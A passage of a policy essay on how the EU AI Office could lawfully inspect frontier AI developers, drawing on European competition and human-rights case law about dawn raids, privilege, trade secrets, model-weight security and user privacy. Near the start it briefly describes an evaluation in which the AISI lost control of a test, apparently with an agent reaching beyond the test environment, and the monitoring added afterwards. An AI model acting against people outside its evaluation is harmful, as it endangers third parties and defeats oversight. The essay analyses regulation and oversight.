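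Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, similar to the numbers in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The UK has more experience than the EU. The UK's AISI calls itself the largest government team in the world dedicated to AI safety and security research, but it cannot compel a developer to give it access.

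Even an experienced team can lose control of a test. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By the start of October it could resume most testing. The Commission would need similar protections, especially if it had ordered a developer to switch off logs that might reveal an agent attacking someone outside the test.

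The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations for it. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 govern their independence and selection. When the European Commission assesses whether an expert is independent of AI providers, it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission
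- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

The experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment, keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have their own security protocols or access to someone else's.

The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best-qualified people. Gomez and colleagues report that developers have commissioned evaluations from METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and even a confidentiality agreement might count as a contractual relationship. METR's review of Anthropic shows why such experience is valuable. However, the regulation makes contracts a factor to consider rather than an automatic bar, so the Commission could accept an expert whose only link to a developer was unpaid testing.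 It should be much stricter with a firm that depends on a developer for much of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but they think frontier AI might need a higher threshold because there are so few clients.

They also suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks rather than lead audits. This could help the AI Office with a model that few outsiders understand. But an engineer who left a developer six months ago may have friends there and, in many cases, shares in the company, so the Commission would have to examine the engineer's declaration of interests closely.

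The Commission normally finds experts through a public call for expressions of interest. It can compile the responses into a standing list and appoint people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The standing list and the panel suit an urgent evaluation best, because a new public call would take time and might reveal the Commission's plans.

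A developer may submit reasoned objections to the experts appointed to evaluate its model. The Commission can end an appointment if those objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. To object, the developer has to know who the experts are, and their specialities may reveal the subject of the test. For example, a company that sees three cyberattack specialists on the list will expect to be tested on cyberattacks. The Commission could reduce this risk by appointing a broader team than it needs, or by keeping the most revealing work for its own staff.

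## Rights of the company and of third parties in Europe

A developer can challenge an inspection in court, and if it wins, the regulator may lose the evidence. Two European courts set the limits on inspections. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights to 46 countries. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg reviews the work of EU bodies such as the AI Office under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU has not joined the Convention, but the Charter must protect any right found in both texts at least as well as the Convention does. Neither court appears to have ruled on an inspection under the AI Act, so the relevant rules come mostly from cartel and tax cases.

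Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence, and Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights uses almost the same words. In *Hoechst* (1989), the Court of Justice refused to treat business premises as a home. The European Court of Human Rights later held that they could count as one. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that the protection can cover a company's offices, though officials may intrude further there than in a private house.

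An inspection must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. It can count as an interference even if the company agrees to it. In *Italgomme v Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights treated tax visits as an interference although the companies had agreed to them, because refusing would have brought a penalty. The same would apply if a company let AI Office inspectors in under threat of a fine.

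### What a judge may check before the visit

In September 1998 the Commission suspected Roquette Frères, a French company, of helping to fix prices for the chemical sodium gluconate. French officials asked a judge in Lille for permission to enter by force if the company resisted. The judge agreed the same day, after seeing little more than the Commission's decision and a copy of the *Hoechst* judgment. Roquette Frères let the inspectors in but later argued that the judge should have checked whether there were grounds for suspicion.

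The European Court of Justice held that a national judge asked to authorise a forced search must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Commission has to explain in some detail what it knows, but it can withhold the evidence itself, partly to protect informants. The judge may refuse if the suspected breach is so minor, or the evidence sought so peripheral, that a forced search would be plainly disproportionate, but must first give the Commission a chance to supply any missing explanation. In this case, the Commission's detailed account of secret meetings was enough.

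Article 75a of the AI Act largely copies this test. If an employee told the AI Office that colleagues in Dublin were hiding complaints about unmarked images, officials could describe the cover-up to an Irish judge without naming the employee. The judge might still refuse to authorise force if only a handful of images were involved.

*Roquette Frères* also allows the Commission to apply as a precaution only if it has reason to fear that the company will destroy evidence or resist. The text of Article 75a on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not repeat this condition, but a court would probably still apply it. A tip about deleted logs should satisfy it.

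### Review after the search

*Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014) arose from a search of a bakery company by competition officials during a cartel investigation. The company refused access to some staff folders because it considered them private, and the authority fined it about €11,500, according to Mondaq's *Dawn Raids Under Czech Law Violate Right to Respect for Private Life*. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. Its *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* lists three problems: no judge had approved the search beforehand, no court had properly examined afterwards whether it was necessary, and there were no rules on destroying the copies taken.

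The judgment does not require a warrant for every inspection. Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow* attributes the breach to inadequate review after the inspection, but also argues that the case casts doubt on the Commission's power to inspect companies without a judge's prior approval. Mondaq's *ECJ Largely Confirms EU Commission's Dawn Raid Powers* explains that the Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), holding that later review is sufficient.

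An AI Office inspection would probably meet the requirement for judicial review, because the company can challenge the decision before the EU courts immediately. The safeguards for copies made during an inspection are weaker, because Article 75a has no rule on returning or destroying them. The AI Office would have to rely on Article 78, the AI Act's general confidentiality provision, which requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

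*Vinci v France* (2015) was about what a court must do when a company objects to particular files. French officials suspected two construction companies of collusion over building and renovating hospitals and clinics. They copied some employees' entire work mailboxes, including emails with lawyers. The government said only about ten messages were private or privileged.

In *Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found fault because the companies could not read the files or raise objections during the search, and the French judge who later heard their complaint checked only the formalities. The court said the judge should have examined the specific documents the companies complained about and, where appropriate, ordered officials to return or delete them. It did not object to the search itself or to the volume of data. Officials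 had tried to limit the search to the subject of their investigation, and had left the companies a copy of the files and an inventory with hashes. Two years later, in *Janssen Cilag v France*, the court accepted another broad seizure because the safeguards had worked in practice, according to Mondaq's *Janssen Cilag SAS v France*.

The AI Office could therefore copy an engineer's whole mailbox, as long as the company could dispute individual messages before a judge willing to read them. The company would also need time and a way to search the copy, because an inventory of 400,000 files with names like "run_0417.log" would not help it much.

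### Keeping to the stated subject

In *Deutsche Bahn*, the Court of Justice objected to inspectors having been briefed about freight terminals. It accepted that inspectors need background information, but required that information to "relate solely to the subject-matter of the inspection" (quoted in Chilling Competition, 2015). Steptoe's *The Fine Line Between Fortuitous Discovery and Fishing Expedition* contrasts this kind of search with a genuine chance find, which the Commission may follow up by opening a new investigation.

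The same would apply if inspectors checking a chatbot's image labels came across an email about a failed test of the underlying model. If nobody had told them to look for it, the AI Office could start a separate inquiry based on it. In *Roquette Frères*, the court explained that a company could not defend itself properly if the Commission could rely on documents unrelated to the inspection's purpose. A developer would cite this reasoning against the wider use Article 75a seems to allow.

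The AI Office should keep a record of what it tells inspectors before a visit. Otherwise it may struggle to prove that they found evidence by accident. If the EU courts annul the decision ordering an inspection, the Commission cannot use the evidence from it.

### Suspicion that rests on a record

In February 2017 the Commission ordered inspections of several French supermarket groups, including Casino and Les Mousquetaires, which it suspected of exchanging commercial information. Much of its evidence came from interviews with 13 suppliers, some held as late as the day before the decision, according to Hengeler Mueller (2022). The Commission's only record of what the suppliers said was its own internal notes.

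The supermarkets argued that the Commission should have recorded the interviews, and in March 2023 they won. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023) explains that the duty to record applies even before a formal investigation opens, if the interview is meant to collect information about the subject of an investigation. The Commission may choose any form of recording, including audio. Without the interviews, the Commission did not have enough evidence to justify the inspections, so the court annulled the decisions more than six years after the Commission made them.

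The AI Office's inspections may well start with a conversation with a former employee. Clifford Chance's *Intermarche and casino Judgments* (2023) notes that the duty to record interviews comes from competition regulations. The AI Act has no obvious equivalent, but a developer would still argue that a regulator's own notes cannot prove that it had a reasonable suspicion. Recording the conversation takes little effort and avoids this argument. The recording could identify a whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous, so the AI Office should store it separately and put only a summary without names in the main file.

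The evidence also has to support every part of an inspection decision. In its review of the Commission's inspections of tyre makers, the General Court upheld the decision for the main period of suspected coordination but annulled it for an earlier one, according to Mondaq's *Fishing Expedition or Legitimate Dawn Raid*. The AI Office should therefore not assume that complaints about one version of a chatbot allow it to search the records of the previous three versions.

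### Could a random audit be lawful?

These competition cases all began with a suspicion. *Italgomme* is the best guide to whether a random audit, which would begin without one, is allowed.

The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 after Italian tax officials and the Revenue Police entered the offices of a group of companies and asked for accounts, company books and other records, often covering several years. Many of the authorisations gave no reason for the visit, and Italian case law did not require one. The Court found a breach because officials had "unfettered discretion" over when to inspect and what to demand, and no court could effectively review their choices.

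The argument for random audits is that the court did not require suspicion. It applied its usual safeguards less strictly to tax audits because these check information that taxpayers already have a duty to provide. It was prepared to accept selection criteria that do not imply wrongdoing, such as the size of a business or a long gap since its last audit, provided that they bind officials. Frontier developers have similar duties to document their models and report incidents, and a regulator needs some way to check what they submit. The court worried that officials could hide arbitrary choices behind criteria if nobody knew which businesses they inspected. A public draw among all developers above a computing threshold would give officials less discretion than the Italian criteria did.

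A developer would reply that the court relaxed its safeguards for tax, and that a judge in a competition case must still find reasonable suspicion before allowing force. An AI inspection may also be more intrusive than examining invoices, since officials could copy source code and private messages. The court scrutinises a measure more strictly when officials take a large amount of information. Choosing companies by lottery also leaves open what inspectors should look for. Inspectors who suspect nothing in particular will find it hard to define the subject of their inspection, and the court criticised Italian law for allowing purely exploratory visits.

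Article 75a does not settle whether the AI Office may inspect a company chosen at random. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open an investigation, but it may inspect before opening one, and the article does not expressly require suspicion for such an inspection. If the company refused entry, however, a national judge could ask what the AI Office suspected, and the Office would have no answer. A random inspection under the present law would therefore probably work only if the company cooperated.

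A new law could do better by following the instructions the court gave Italy. It would need these rules:

- The draw binds officials, and the regulator publishes a list of the companies it has visited.
- The audit covers a short, fixed set of records, such as the logs of who has had access to the model's weights.
- Inspectors explain on arrival the reasons for the audit, its scope, the company's right to professional help and the consequences of refusing.
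- A judge can give a quick, binding ruling on a complaint before the audit ends.

With those rules and no power to force entry, a random audit would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. The court considered the Italian system again in a later case, *Agrisud*. CBA's *The Agrisud judgment and the future of tax inspection powers in Italy* (2026) reads that judgment as a call for stricter authorisation and better judicial oversight, so a vague statute would probably fail.

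### Making engineers explain a safety decision

Suppose a developer launched a chatbot even though a test had shown that it often failed to mark synthetic images, and inspectors want the developer's engineers to explain why.

The main precedent is *Orkem* (1989), in which the Commission ordered a French chemicals company to answer questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company has no general right to silence and must provide facts and existing documents even if they help to prove a breach. But the Commission has to prove the breach itself, so it cannot force the company to admit one. Lexgo's *Defence rights during dawn raids* (2013) describes the same protection during surprise inspections.

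The answers in the table are predictions, because no court has applied *Orkem* to an AI developer.

| Question | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|
| What share of the test images lacked a mark? | Yes, this is a fact |
| Who approved the launch, and which test results had they seen? | Yes |
| How does the chatbot add the mark? | Yes, the AI Office can order explanations of an AI system |
| Why did you launch with that result? | It can probably refuse if the answer would amount to admitting fault |
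| Did you knowingly break the marking rule? | No |

Inspectors will most want to ask why a developer launched its model, and that question is the hardest to classify under *Orkem*. A developer can describe the trade-offs it discussed without admitting wrongdoing. But the size of a fine can depend on whether a breach was intentional or negligent, so a question about motive may require the company to supply part of the case against it. Inspectors could avoid the problem by copying the minutes of the launch meeting, because *Orkem* does not protect existing documents.

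Individual engineers have a stronger right to silence if they personally face a punitive penalty, as the Court of Justice held in *DB v Consob* (2021), an insider-dealing case. The AI Act's fines fall mainly on companies, so an employee could rarely rely on this right unless the same facts might lead to a prosecution.

The company may also withhold some legal advice. Since *AM & S* (1982), EU law has protected communications with an independent lawyer about the company's defence, if the lawyer is entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers. Officials inspecting Akzo's British premises in 2003 had copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The court reasoned that an employee cannot be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer, whatever professional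 rules apply.

Under this rule, inspectors could probably read advice about a launch from an American developer's general counsel in San Francisco, or from a Californian law firm with no European lawyers. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion would not make it privileged. One drawback of the rule is that companies may put fewer honest doubts about a launch in writing.

Whether in-house legal advice is protected could depend on who carries out the inspection. A national authority standing in for the AI Office follows its own law, and Irish law generally protects such advice. Irish inspectors might therefore be barred from reading an email that AI Office officials could read. If the company and the inspectors disagree about whether a document is protected, inspectors in competition cases can put it in a sealed envelope until the EU courts decide. The AI Office would be wise to do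 the same, because officials who had already read the document would still know its contents if the courts ruled it protected.

### Business secrets and model weights

A developer cannot refuse a valid demand from the AI Office merely because the answer contains a business secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep such information confidential, expressly including trade secrets and source code. Model weights would almost certainly count as trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data that are strictly necessary, and must protect them with adequate cybersecurity and delete them when they are no longer needed.

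Secrets can still leak to a competitor through the right of defence. If the Commission uses one developer's documents as evidence against another, the accused company needs to see them. The European Commission's implementing rules handle this with a data room, in which a few named outsiders can read the unredacted file for the accused company but may not pass on its contents. It has several conditions:

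- Access starts only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings.
- The company gives the Commission the names of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts in advance.
- None of them may be employed by the company. If one later takes a job with it or a competitor, during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.
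- The Commission decides how long access lasts and whether people have to read some documents at its premises.
- In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than the defence justifies.

If a developer wants this protection, the Commission can require it to identify each secret, justify the claim and supply a redacted version. If the developer does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the developer has one week to object.

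The data room protects documents from competitors but does not stop anyone from stealing model weights from the regulator. There is no public report of such a theft, but hackers have stolen companies' secrets from an EU regulator before. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech Covid vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online the following month.

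Stolen weights could do more damage than stolen documents. The thief could run the model, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody could recall it. Giving a regulator a copy also gives thieves a second target. If the developer and the regulator each had an independent 2% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of the weights being stolen would rise from 2% to about 4%. A regulator that held the weights of ten developers might lose all of them in one break-in.

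The Commission can usually avoid taking a copy of the model by testing it where the developer hosts it. The developer has a good argument for this arrangement because the Commission may collect only what is strictly necessary. The argument would fail if the Commission had evidence that the developer was tampering with tests on its own machines. If the Commission then takes a copy, it should use an isolated computer, encrypt the copy, require two people to unlock it and set a date for deleting it.

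### Employees' messages and *Meta v Commission*

A large demand for documents can expose private information about employees who have done nothing wrong. In May 2020 the Commission, which was investigating Facebook (now Meta) under competition law, ordered it to produce every internal document that matched a long list of search terms. Meta objected that phrases as ordinary as "big question" and "not good for us" would bring in irrelevant documents, some containing medical and family information about its staff.

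In October 2020 the president of the General Court suspended part of the demand until the Commission arranged better protection. The Commission then created a virtual data room for documents with sensitive personal information. A few of its officials could examine them there with Meta's lawyers present, and only the relevant documents would go into the case file. In May 2023 the General Court dismissed Meta's case (*Meta v Commission*, T-451/20). It found that Meta had not shown the demand to be excessive and that the data room protected the sensitive material well enough.

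The judgment helps the AI Office because it means a search may catch private material as long as someone filters it before it reaches the file. It also suggests that a demand could go wrong if its search terms are too broad. Employees of an AI developer use words like "attack", "dangerous" and "escape" every day, so a search for those words alone would return a huge number of messages. A better search would combine them with a model version, a date range and the names of the people on the project.

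In *Roquette Frères*, the European Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission's inspection power does not cover documents unrelated to the company's business. An inspector often has to open a message to find out what it is about, but should set aside a private one, such as an engineer's note to a doctor, as soon as its nature is clear. The company can help by marking private folders, and a second official outside the case team could check any that look suspicious.

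### Users' conversations

Users are in a worse position than staff because they will rarely know about the inspection and will have no lawyer present. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and sex lives, and EU law gives extra protection to data about all three.

The AI Office must follow Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, while national authorities and developers must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is very similar. Both laws require an authority to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to keep the data no longer than necessary. The GDPR allows companies to disclose data when EU law obliges them to, so it does not entitle a developer to refuse a valid order. But a developer could fairly object to an order for every conversation from the past year.

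Users normally have a right to know who has obtained their data. The law allows exceptions where telling them would harm an investigation or take disproportionate effort, and writing to millions of people during a surprise inspection would do both. The AI Office could publish a notice once secrecy is no longer necessary. Users can complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, but only if they learn that their data was obtained.

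The limit on how the AI Office may use the information it collects also protects users. If an inspector reads a conversation in which a user admits to tax fraud, the AI Office should not pass the conversation to the tax authorities.

Inspectors can answer most questions without reading many conversations. To check whether a chatbot marks its images, they may need only the image files and the model version that produced each one. If they do need the text, they could proceed like this:

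1. Filter the logs on the developer's own system by date, version and type of request.
2. Draw a random sample, sized in the same way as a test of the model.
3. Replace names, email addresses and account numbers with codes.
4. Read the sample on site, and copy only the conversations that bear on the suspected breach.
5. Record who opened each copy, and delete the copies when the case and any appeals are over.

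The inspectors should choose the filter and draw the sample themselves, or a dishonest developer could leave out the worst conversations. Even with names removed, a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer may be easy to identify. Because an appeal can take years, a copied conversation may stay in the AI Office's files long after the user has deleted the original.
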